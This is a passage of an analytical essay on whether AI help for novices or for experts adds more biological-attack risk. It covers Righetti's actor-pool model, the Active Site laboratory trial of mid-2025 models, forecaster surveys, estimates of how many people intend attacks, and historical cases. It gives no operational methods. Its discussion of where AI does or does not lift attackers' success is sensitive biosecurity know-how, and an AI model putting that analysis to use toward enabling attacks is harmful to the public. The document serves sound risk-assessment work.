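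There is some reason to doubt the survey's conditional forecasts. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecasts were reliable, the risk should then have been around 1.5 percent. But the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outcome, and their median was again 0.3 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent after they learned that mid-2025 models had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. Forecasters may give less weight to an actual test score than to a hypothetical one.

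They did treat novices' practical success as important. In the later survey, the median risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks in a future trial, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. Success rises tenfold between these two cases while risk rises only about fourfold, which would fit with novices supplying a little over a third of the risk in the 5 percent case, compared with about a quarter in Righetti's model.

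The earlier survey also gives some idea of the effect of safeguards, which Righetti deliberately leaves out of the scenario. The median expert's forecast fell from 1.25 percent back to 0.4 percent if AI models were protected against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But part of the benefit would come from the screening law, which an AI company cannot bring about by adopting a threshold.

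### What the model leaves out

All attacks in the model are equally severe, which is its most important simplification for comparing novices with experts. Righetti suggests that future work could vary the death toll by type of attacker, and the median specialist and the median superforecaster both thought that the chance of escalation would differ between groups.

On the point estimates above, most of the harm that AI adds would come through experts if an expert's attack were more than about seven times as deadly as a novice's. With intent unchanged, the figure is only three and a half. One reviewer expected biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. Some of that gap may reflect experts' better chance of success, which the model already includes. But if an expert's attack were 100 times as deadly, experts would account for more than 90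 percent of the added harm.

In a second scenario, Righetti raises severity for everyone at once by assuming that AI or other tools also help to identify more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000 and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year. In Sandbrink's terms, this scenario combines a higher ceiling with wider access. The higher ceiling adds 38,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 from wider access, but mainly because wider access lets so many more people reach that ceiling. With today's pool of capable people, the same proportional increase would raise expected deaths only from 2,000 to about 7,000 a year.

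The model leaves out organised groups, states, accidents, and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Its limit of five people excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that worked on biological and chemical weapons. Righetti therefore regards the results as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

Righetti chose to model only lone actors partly because they are among the least capable attackers today and so have the most to gain from AI, whereas groups with moderate resources can plausibly succeed already. That is a sensible way to look for a large effect, but it assumes part of what the actor-pool argument needs to establish, which limits the model's support for a novice threshold. The model can compare novices with experts working alone, but its numbers would not change if an AI system transformed a state weapons programme or a well-funded group of twenty scientists.

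## Whether AI makes novices capable

Righetti's AI scenario begins with an imagined laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a real one, and Righetti was a senior author of the resulting study. It is the best public evidence on whether AI raises novices' success rate, and the models tested made little measurable difference.

### The Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools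 blocked. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff set goals and taught safety but gave no technical instruction, and participants could not ask anyone else for help.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

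With only nine successes, the comparison is imprecise. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent interval from roughly a 10-point loss with AI to a 7-point gain. This interval excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, but only for these tasks and models. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

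Hong and colleagues also combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. Based on this model, novices with AI would succeed an estimated 1.42 times as often at a typical task of this kind as those without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals are wide enough that AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

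Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead.

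The outcome surprised most people who had tried to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 forecasters, whose median predictions were 12 percent success with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16. Forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI, but they overestimated AI's contribution much more. This is also a reason for caution about Righetti's model, since several of its inputs draw on the judgement of similar experts.

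### A smaller trial, and tests on paper

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had a more encouraging result for AI but only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a routine three-day task to employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group finished, compared with one in the internet-only group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet-only group.

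The difference after two attempts is therefore one person, and experts had offered help to anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that participants vary too much for significance tests to be useful in such studies, and that researchers should concentrate on recording how people use AI. They had noticed, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Such observations can explain why AI helps or fails to help, but estimating risk still requires a success rate, which only larger trials can supply.

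AI helps novices far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

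The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar result when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent with AI, which is 2.7 times as likely. The article also quotes AISI's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. That doesn't by itself show uplift, because some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without one.

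### Why the help did not carry over to the laboratory

One explanation is that novices do not know how to get good help. They may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, which counts somewhat against the idea that novices just needed to use it more. Transformer reports that in safety tests at Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

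Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and can't easily get from text. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak (October 2026), argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a protection. The trial gives this argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

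The models' own mistakes also mattered. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked at one core task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen correctly but only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

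The notebooks suggested otherwise. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41 percent of those with a workable plan, not the 21 percent the original data had implied. The higher figure may overstate novices' practical skill, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful in general. Still, much of the failure happened in planning, before the practical work began.

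### Newer models, and tests with experts

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect. How much larger is uncertain, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. After seeing the 2025 results, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis appeared, and the 2026 figure now looks low.

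No public laboratory trial as large as Active Site's appears to have tested 2026 models. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, provide some evidence, but only about written work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for virology work and for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

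Direct comparisons of novices and experts are rare. The OpenAI experiment that Walsh used comes close, because half of its 100 participants had doctorates and half were students who had studied some biology. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and written accuracy is a poor measure of success in a laboratory. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that people who know more get more out of the same model, which is one reason some critics think expert uplift will come first.

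An essay on the trial's lessons, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), calls for pilot trials with teams of experts. These would be harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and it is not obvious how to score success when the work is new. Until someone runs them, any comparison of novice and expert uplift will rely on written tests and guesses for the experts.

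### What volunteers can show about attackers

Active Site's participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. A committed attacker might work harder than they did, or might be too erratic to work as steadily. Random assignment can't settle this, because it makes the two groups of participants similar to each other but not to attackers.

Working in the laboratory was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a workspace or hide what they were doing, and they practised the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. In other ways it was harder, because they had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and could not study at home. All of them worked at a single site, so a quirk of its equipment or stock could have affected how useful the models' advice was.

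The models in the trial were also at least six months old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The project took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and according to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release are still a good guide. This would work best where a company can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards. It would be of little use for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot withdraw it.

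### How long people keep trying

Volunteers who attend nearly every session also differ from attackers in persistence. Righetti estimates that among would-be attackers who have put in a month of work, about half drop out each time the required effort doubles. Roughly a third would still be trying after three months, a sixth after six months and a twelfth after a year. The estimate draws on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, with diets and gym memberships as a rough check. It is uncertain, especially for long efforts, with a range of 2 to 30 percent for those who last a year.

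Success comes late for novices. The median forecaster in Righetti's survey gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of laboratory success after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after a year. The two estimates can be combined by following 1,000 graduates who have each put in a month:

| When they stop | Graduates | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 680 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
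| Between 3 and 6 months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| Between 6 and 12 months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| After 12 months or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |

The total is about ten successes, or 1 percent, which is Righetti's figure for graduates today. More than half come from the 80 people who last a year. In Righetti's own, more detailed calculation, people who last a year account for 63 percent of successes, and everyone who lasts at least six months accounts for 85 percent.

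If AI doubled the chances of those 80 people and helped nobody else, it would add fewer than six successes per 1,000. If it gave everyone who lasts three months the chance of success that now takes a year of work, the total would rise from ten to about 22. If it gave people that chance after one month, the total would be 70. To enlarge the pool greatly, AI therefore has to help the large majority who would otherwise give up within months. This demanding condition also applies to the AI scenario in Righetti's model. For 11 percent of all graduates to succeed, about a third of those who last three months would have to do so, unless AI also helped people who stop sooner.

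AI could also make people less likely to give up, but participants' behaviour in the Active Site trial showed no sign of this. In each group, 64 people attended enough sessions to count as having completed the study. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell over the eight weeks. However, more of the AI group started the tasks, and they progressed further, which might encourage someone to continue. Participants were also paid, which may have hidden a difference that would appear among unpaid people working alone.

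### The measured effect in the break-even condition

In Righetti's model, science graduates would make about 13 times as many attempts as expert biologists, but graduates who succeed in the laboratory are less likely than experts to overcome the obstacles outside it. If both groups' attacks are equally severe, AI adds more harm through graduates than through experts when the percentage-point increase in graduates' laboratory success is more than about a fifth of the increase for experts.

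Two calculations apply the trial's results to this condition. The first multiplies the model's 1 percent success rate for graduates by the ratio for a typical task. The second converts the estimate for the three core tasks to percentage points, using the internet group's 6.6 percent, and adds them to the 1 percent. The table shows each calculation at the central estimate and at the top of the interval. The last column gives the success rate that experts, now at 20 percent, would need to add as many attacks as the graduates.

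| Assumed effect on graduates | Graduates' laboratory success | Added attacks per 1,000 years | Matching expert success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times (central) | 1% → 1.4% | 0.7 | 22% |
| 2.62 times (top of interval) | 1% → 2.6% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 2.1 points (central) | 1% → 3.1% | 3.3 | 31% |
| 8.9 points (top of interval) | 1% → 9.9% | 13.9 | 67% |

At the bottom of either interval, AI adds no attacks through graduates. On the first row, it raises the total from all groups by about 9 percent. Experts would add more attacks than graduates if the same models raised experts' success rate by slightly over two percentage points, which would not be surprising given how much they gained in the written tests. The actor-pool argument's claim about *equal* help still holds, since graduates can do more harm in total even if each gains much less than an expert. But the trial does not provide evidence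 that mid-2025 models gave novices enough help for that to happen.

The ratio is probably a better guide than the gain in percentage points. The trial's tasks were simpler than a complete project, and its participants were paid to stay. The model's 1 percent is a share of everyone who starts, including those who give up early. A two-point gain among people who kept attending could be well under one point among everyone who starts.

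If AI helped nobody else, graduates would overtake experts once their success rate passed 3.75 percent. How close they are to that rate depends on whether the trial's effect is treated as a ratio or as a gain in percentage points. Getting there from 1 percent requires a 3.75-fold increase, which is well above the top of the trial's interval, but the same increase is a gain of 2.75 points, only slightly more than the central estimate.

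## Whether intent, not skill, is what limits attacks

Laboratory trials can show whether AI makes people more capable, but not whether capable people would attack anyone. Critics of the actor-pool argument think that very few would, and that this is the main reason biological attacks are rare.

### Why skilled people rarely attack

The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, as Transformer points out, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. More people have advanced training in biology now than in 2001, but that year's anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Two specialists interviewed by Transformer attributed this at least partly to motive. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's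 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

People who want to commit violence usually have reasons to choose a weapon other than a contagious disease. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They regard contagious diseases as bad weapons because an attacker cannot time them, aim them or easily protect their own side. For almost any practical goal, simpler weapons are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI is making those weapons easier to use as well, so Olvera argues that it has not yet much changed which weapon an attacker would choose.

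Righetti collected similar points from the literature and interviews. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and many want attention for a cause. A contagious disease might also kill the people they claim to fight for. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Lone actors have fewer allies to worry about, but they tend to choose simple plots.

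This is a strong case that intent is rare, although the restraint of trained biologists is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If 10,000 Americans had earned these doctorates in each of the past 25 years, they would have worked for a total of about 3 million years. Righetti assumes that a million experts would make 0.3 serious attempts a year. At that rate, 3 million years of work would produce about one attempt, which would probably fail. A rate ten times higher would produce about nine, and investigators would probably have noticed some of them. The record therefore suggests that the rate is not far above one attempt a year per million experts, but not that it is any lower than the rate in Righetti's model, where AI raises the risk sevenfold.

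How much we can infer from the record also depends on how many of these people could succeed. Two experts whom Olvera consulted disagreed widely. One estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 Americans in academia have the skills and equipment, and perhaps up to three times as many if the private sector is counted. The other started from a larger group but applied stricter conditions, including long unsupervised access to a laboratory, and ended with 40 to 70. If only 70 people were capable and one in 1,000 of them made an attempt each year, there would be fewer than two attempts in 25 years. With 10,000 capable people, there would be 250. The absence of attacks is good evidence that intent is rare only if many people are already capable, so a critic who thinks almost nobody is capable can't use it to argue that skilled people rarely want to attack.

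### Three ways intent could be the limit

The claim that intent is the binding constraint can mean several things, with different implications for AI. In a hypothetical population of a million people, ten want to commit a mass-casualty attack and 1 percent have the skill to do it. An AI system then raises the skilled share to 10 percent.

| How intent limits attacks | Expected successes without AI | With AI |
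|---|---|---|
| Hard cap: anyone who wants the skill can already get it | 10 | 10 |
| Skill and intent are unrelated, so they multiply | 0.1 | 1 |
| No overlap: nobody who wants to attack has the skill | 0 | 0.9 |

The historical record does not fit the claim that intent is the only limit on attacks. If it were, every would-be attacker would find a way to succeed, by studying or by recruiting someone, with or without AI. Helping novices would then add nothing, and AI could increase the harm only by making each attack worse or by creating new would-be attackers. But in a database that Righetti uses, only ten of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent succeeded, and obtaining one is only part of an attack. The true success rate may be lower still, because such databases probably miss more failures than successes.

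If the expected number of successful attacks is the number of would-be attackers times their chance of success, rare intent lowers that number, but AI still increases it. With one would-be attacker instead of ten, the expected number would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, still a tenfold increase. Whether that increase is worth preventing depends on how much harm each attack would do. If intent is equally rare among novices and experts, its rarity doesn't change which group's uplift adds more harm, because it reduces the added harm from both by the same factor.

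If no one has both skill and intent, skill matters a great deal even though intent is rare. The 0.9 in the table assumes that AI helps would-be attackers as often as it helps other unskilled people. About 9 percent of the unskilled become capable, which is 0.9 of the ten would-be attackers. Helping experts could not have this effect, because they already have the skill and, in this example, none of them wants to attack. This version of the intent objection gives the most support to a novice threshold, and its best-known statement comes from the head of an AI company.

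### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both ability and motive, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to start an epidemic today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. A disturbed loner may want to, but lacks the discipline or the skill. Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner the ability of a trained virologist.

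The essay supports the negative correlation with a character sketch instead of data, and most of its examples of actual attackers are skilled people. Amodei concedes in a footnote that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He replies that a negative correlation would produce this pattern when successful attacks are difficult. If, for example, one in 10,000 skilled people and one in 1,000 unskilled people want to attack, then a population of 10,000 skilled and 1 million unskilled people would include one skilled would-be attacker and 1,000 unskilled ones. If only the skilled can succeed, every successful attacker will be skilled, even though motive is ten times as common among the unskilled. If AI then made 1 percent of the unskilled capable, it would add ten capable would-be attackers to the existing one.

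That reasoning is sound for attacks that demand great skill, but it explains less convincingly why terrorists in general are well educated, because most terrorism uses simple weapons. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists, which they attributed partly to frustrated career hopes and partly to habits of mind. People with a technical education can evidently have violent motives too, at least within organised movements, and a degree does not guarantee the promising career that Amodei expects to deter people from attacks.

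However, Gambetta and Hertog's finding supports the actor-pool argument about where to set the threshold. An engineer with no laboratory training is a novice by the definition used here, and fits the description in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. If extremists include many engineers and few virologists, the people with motive are concentrated in the group that AI might newly enable. These engineers would also be better at planning, and probably more patient, than Amodei's loner.

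In the survey that supplied some of Righetti's inputs, both specialists and superforecasters thought biologists with doctorates were far more likely than other people to spend a month or more trying to make an epidemic weapon. Righetti reports central estimates of about one in 100,000 a year for experts and one in 10 million for novices. This hundredfold difference is in the opposite direction to the one Amodei suggests.

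The two views may be less opposed than they seem, because Amodei writes about motive, while the forecasters were predicting attempts. Whether people attempt an attack also depends on whether they expect to succeed. Righetti compares a person who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success with one who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. The second is more likely to begin, even if both want the same thing. Novices could therefore have more motive than experts but make fewer attempts, because most of them know they would fail. If so, they would make more attempts once AI improved their chances, and an intent rate measured today would understate the later danger.

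Amodei says the best objection to his view is that people who gain an ability may still not use it. Disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI guiding them. They may also fear infecting themselves or want a weapon that better suits their fantasies. If so, the expected number of successes in the table would stay at zero after AI arrived, because whatever kept these people from acquiring the skill would also keep them from using the help.

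He considers this weak protection. Loners' motives can change without warning, ideological terrorists have shown that they can work patiently towards an attack, and a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years. That conclusion depends on how often such a motive arises, which the essay does not estimate. Costly safeguards would be very well justified if it arose every ten years, but poorly justified if it arose once in 10,000.

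### How researchers estimate intent

Estimating how often people would attempt something that has never succeeded requires comparisons with other kinds of violence. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, noted that only a few empirical studies of biological terrorism existed, and that many of those grouped it with chemical, radiological and nuclear terrorism. Righetti's requirement of a month of work rules out someone who tells a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, or who would press a button but never build anything.

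The table shows the main comparisons from Righetti's appendix, converted to the same unit. The last column gives Righetti's opinion of how well each comparison estimates how often people would try to start an epidemic.

| Basis for the estimate | Attempts a year per million people | Righetti's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts to obtain biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 | About right, or slightly low |
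| Past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could | 0.002 | Too low |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 0.0025 | About right |
| US mass shootings | 0.08 (0.015 for those in public) | More than ten times too high |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.0005 (0.00003 to 0.008) | Probably too low |
| Survey, for novices | 0.1 (0.01 to 10) | Too high |
| Survey, for experts | 10 (0.03 to 33) | Too high |

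The central estimates for non-experts differ by a factor of 200, partly because each comparison requires judging how similar another crime is to an epidemic attack. Killing a president and starting an epidemic both take planning, but presidential assassins have a particular target and may not want to harm anyone else. Mass shooters are willing to kill strangers, but a shooting can take less than a month of work. There are also very few past cases. The estimate from past plotters rests on one strong case and six possible ones since 1970, so reclassifying two or three of them would change it considerably.

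The estimate from beliefs has a different weakness, because it multiplies several guesses. Righetti begins with Americans whose views might, in an extreme form, justify mass death, such as apocalyptic believers and people who think humanity should not exist. Righetti puts them at roughly 0.2 percent of adults, partly by comparing the sizes of online forums, where it is hard to tell believers from people who are joking. Righetti then estimates how many hold the extreme version, how many of those would act on it violently in a given year, and how many of the violent would choose an epidemic. The estimate of how many would act violently is guided by rates of violence among jihadists and the far right, but the share who would choose an epidemic is little more than a guess. The result is about one attempt every ten years across all US adults, with a 90 percent range from one every seven months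 to one every 180 years.

Survey answers avoid these chains of calculation but depend on whom the researchers ask. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and similar places, and all reported expertise in biosecurity, laboratory biology or both. That background prepares them well to judge how hard a virus is to make, but not necessarily how many people would want to make one. Righetti suspects that some participants misread the question, since two gave answers implying an intent rate of one in 1,000.

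#### Plots that nobody reports

Estimates based on past cases all miss plots that never became public. US authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent, and would-be attackers who give up after a few weeks may never be noticed. For one toxin involved in several US criminal cases, Righetti found about eight public incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was more than ten a year, over 30 times as high.

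Counting unreported plots raises the estimated intent rate, which counts against the claim that hardly anyone wants to attack. Most of these plots may be by novices, who are more likely than experts to get stuck early and give up. If so, the public record exaggerates how much more inclined experts are to attack. But nobody outside government can check this, and a 30-fold adjustment for one toxin can't safely be applied to epidemic weapons.

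#### Two estimates that differ thirtyfold

Righetti's own figures also depend heavily on judgement. The model uses 0.03 attempts a year per million science graduates, but the detailed appendix arrives at 0.001, which is 30 times lower. Part of the difference may come from the comparison with presidential assassination plots. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million years of adult life, while the main text has 32 plots in the same period. The appendix is right, because US adults have lived a combined 13 billion years or so since the Second World War.

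The higher figure looks hard to reconcile with some of the comparisons. It is one attempt a year for every 33 million graduates, twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, although Righetti believes epidemic attempts are more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. Combined with the model's rates for the other groups, it implies about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years. The database Righetti used records 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins over a similar period, and not all of them wanted to start an epidemic. The model's rate can be right only if the great majority of attempts go unrecorded. That is possible, given what the specialists said about the toxin, but the lower figure is at least as plausible.

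If the intent rate is 30 times lower for everyone, the extra deaths in Righetti's AI scenario fall from 12,000 a year to about 400. That would weaken the case for expensive safeguards, but novices would still account for almost nine-tenths of the attacks that AI adds. If instead only the novices' rate is 30 times lower and the experts' rate stays at 0.3 per million, experts account for about four-fifths of the added attacks.

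The actor-pool argument is therefore more sensitive to the ratio between the groups' intent rates than to how rare intent is overall. In Righetti's model, experts are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack. If that ratio were above about 73 and everything else in the AI scenario stayed the same, experts would add more attacks than all the non-experts combined. If AI did not affect intent, a ratio above about 35 would be enough. The surveyed forecasters' ratio of 100 exceeds both figures. Relying on that survey for such a precise comparison would be unwise, but the survey is the only direct evidence on the ratio, and it favours a focus on experts.

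### What happens when skill and intent rise together

In Righetti's model, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year when graduates' laboratory success and intent both rise, far more than the two increases add separately. This is because the two factors multiply. Raising laboratory success from 1 to 10 percent multiplies graduates' attacks by ten, and raising intent from 0.03 to one per million multiplies them by about 33. If graduates' attacks today count as one unit, these increases add 9 and 32 units separately, or 41 in total. Together they multiply the attacks by about 333 and add about 332 units, roughly eight times as many.

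An intent rate of one in a million is an extreme assumption, more than three times the top of Righetti's range. It would mean 20 serious attempts a year by graduates alone. The result is stronger evidence that the two factors interact than that 100,000 deaths a year are likely.

Because of the same interaction, the strength of the intent objection depends on the rate assumed. At the model's rate of 0.03 per million, each additional percentage point of laboratory success among graduates adds about 780 expected deaths a year, assuming the model's average of 500,000 deaths per completed attack. At the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million, it adds about 26, and at one per million, about 26,000. The same uplift in a laboratory trial could therefore indicate a minor problem or a very serious one.

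### Whether easier attacks would attract more attackers

Intent may be rare partly because attacks are difficult. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically hard and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible. If people like these chose other weapons because the biology was too difficult, skill and intent are not separate constraints, and an AI system that reduced the skill needed would also increase the number of people who intend to carry out such an attack.

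Righetti's assumption that AI would double novices' intent is fairly cautious, given the elevenfold rise in graduates' laboratory success that accompanies it. Together, they make completed attacks by graduates 22 times as frequent. Completed attacks would become 121 times as frequent if attempts rose in proportion to the chance of success, and 11 times as frequent if attempts did not rise at all. No study has measured how attempts respond to the chance of success, so the doubling is a guess within a wide range.

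Olvera's point about other weapons gives good reason to expect a small response. People choose among the available means, and if AI makes every kind of attack easier, an epidemic weapon may be no more attractive than before. The limited evidence from AI misuse is consistent with this. Amodei notes that attackers have already used language models, but not for biology.

However, this kind of substitution protects mainly against people with limited aims. Someone who wants publicity or revenge has many simpler options, and better AI adds to them. Righetti argues that only a weapon of mass destruction could plausibly kill hundreds of thousands of people, so making simpler weapons easier would not satisfy the few who want that many deaths. These few may be a very small share of violent extremists, but they matter most to the actor-pool argument. Olvera accepts that the balance could change for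 others too, for instance if large economic shocks gave more people grievances, or if laboratory automation reduced the competence an attacker needs.

COVID-19 was a partial test of whether publicity raises intent, since it showed everyone how much damage a disease can do. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* concluded that bioterrorism was likely to remain rare and that the pandemic was unlikely to change its course much. Righetti cites research that found no sign of greater interest from Islamic State or al-Qaeda. These findings are mildly reassuring, but the pandemic made biological weapons more prominent without making them easier to produce, and AI might do the reverse.

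Violent intent can also change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Amodei compares methods of mass murder to fads: serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later took its place. In figures from Righetti, the average number of serial killers in one US dataset fell from 768 at its peak in the 1980s to 117 in the early 2010s, while jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Neither change required a new weapon. An intent rate estimated from the past few decades could be several times too high or too low for the next decade, even if AI had no influence on it.

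## Whether skilled attackers account for the worst events

Even if newcomers to the actor pool carry out successful attacks, they might do little damage compared with a few skilled people. If so, the number of possible attackers would be a poor measure of the danger. Trained scientists were behind the best-known attacks, but there have been too few attacks to draw a firm conclusion from that pattern.

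### Who the attackers were

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. In 2010, the US Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins, a government microbiologist, died in 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges, according to CIDRAP's *NRC* (2011), a University of Minnesota news report. His death meant that no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) announced an expert committee's finding that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that their conclusion rested on the whole investigation, much of which the committee had not reviewed. If they were right, the attacker was an expert who acted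 alone.

In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* that the cult member who led the work had a master's degree in organic chemistry. That is more training than a novice has, but less than a doctorate. He also had an organisation's money and staff behind him, so the case is better evidence about organised groups than about experts. Aum also wanted biological weapons, with the express aim of human extinction, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Its scientists are not known to have killed anyone with them.

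The biological attack with the most recorded injuries required much less scientific expertise. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made about 750 people ill in a plot with a nurse as its technical leader. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that they only wanted to keep people from voting in a local election.

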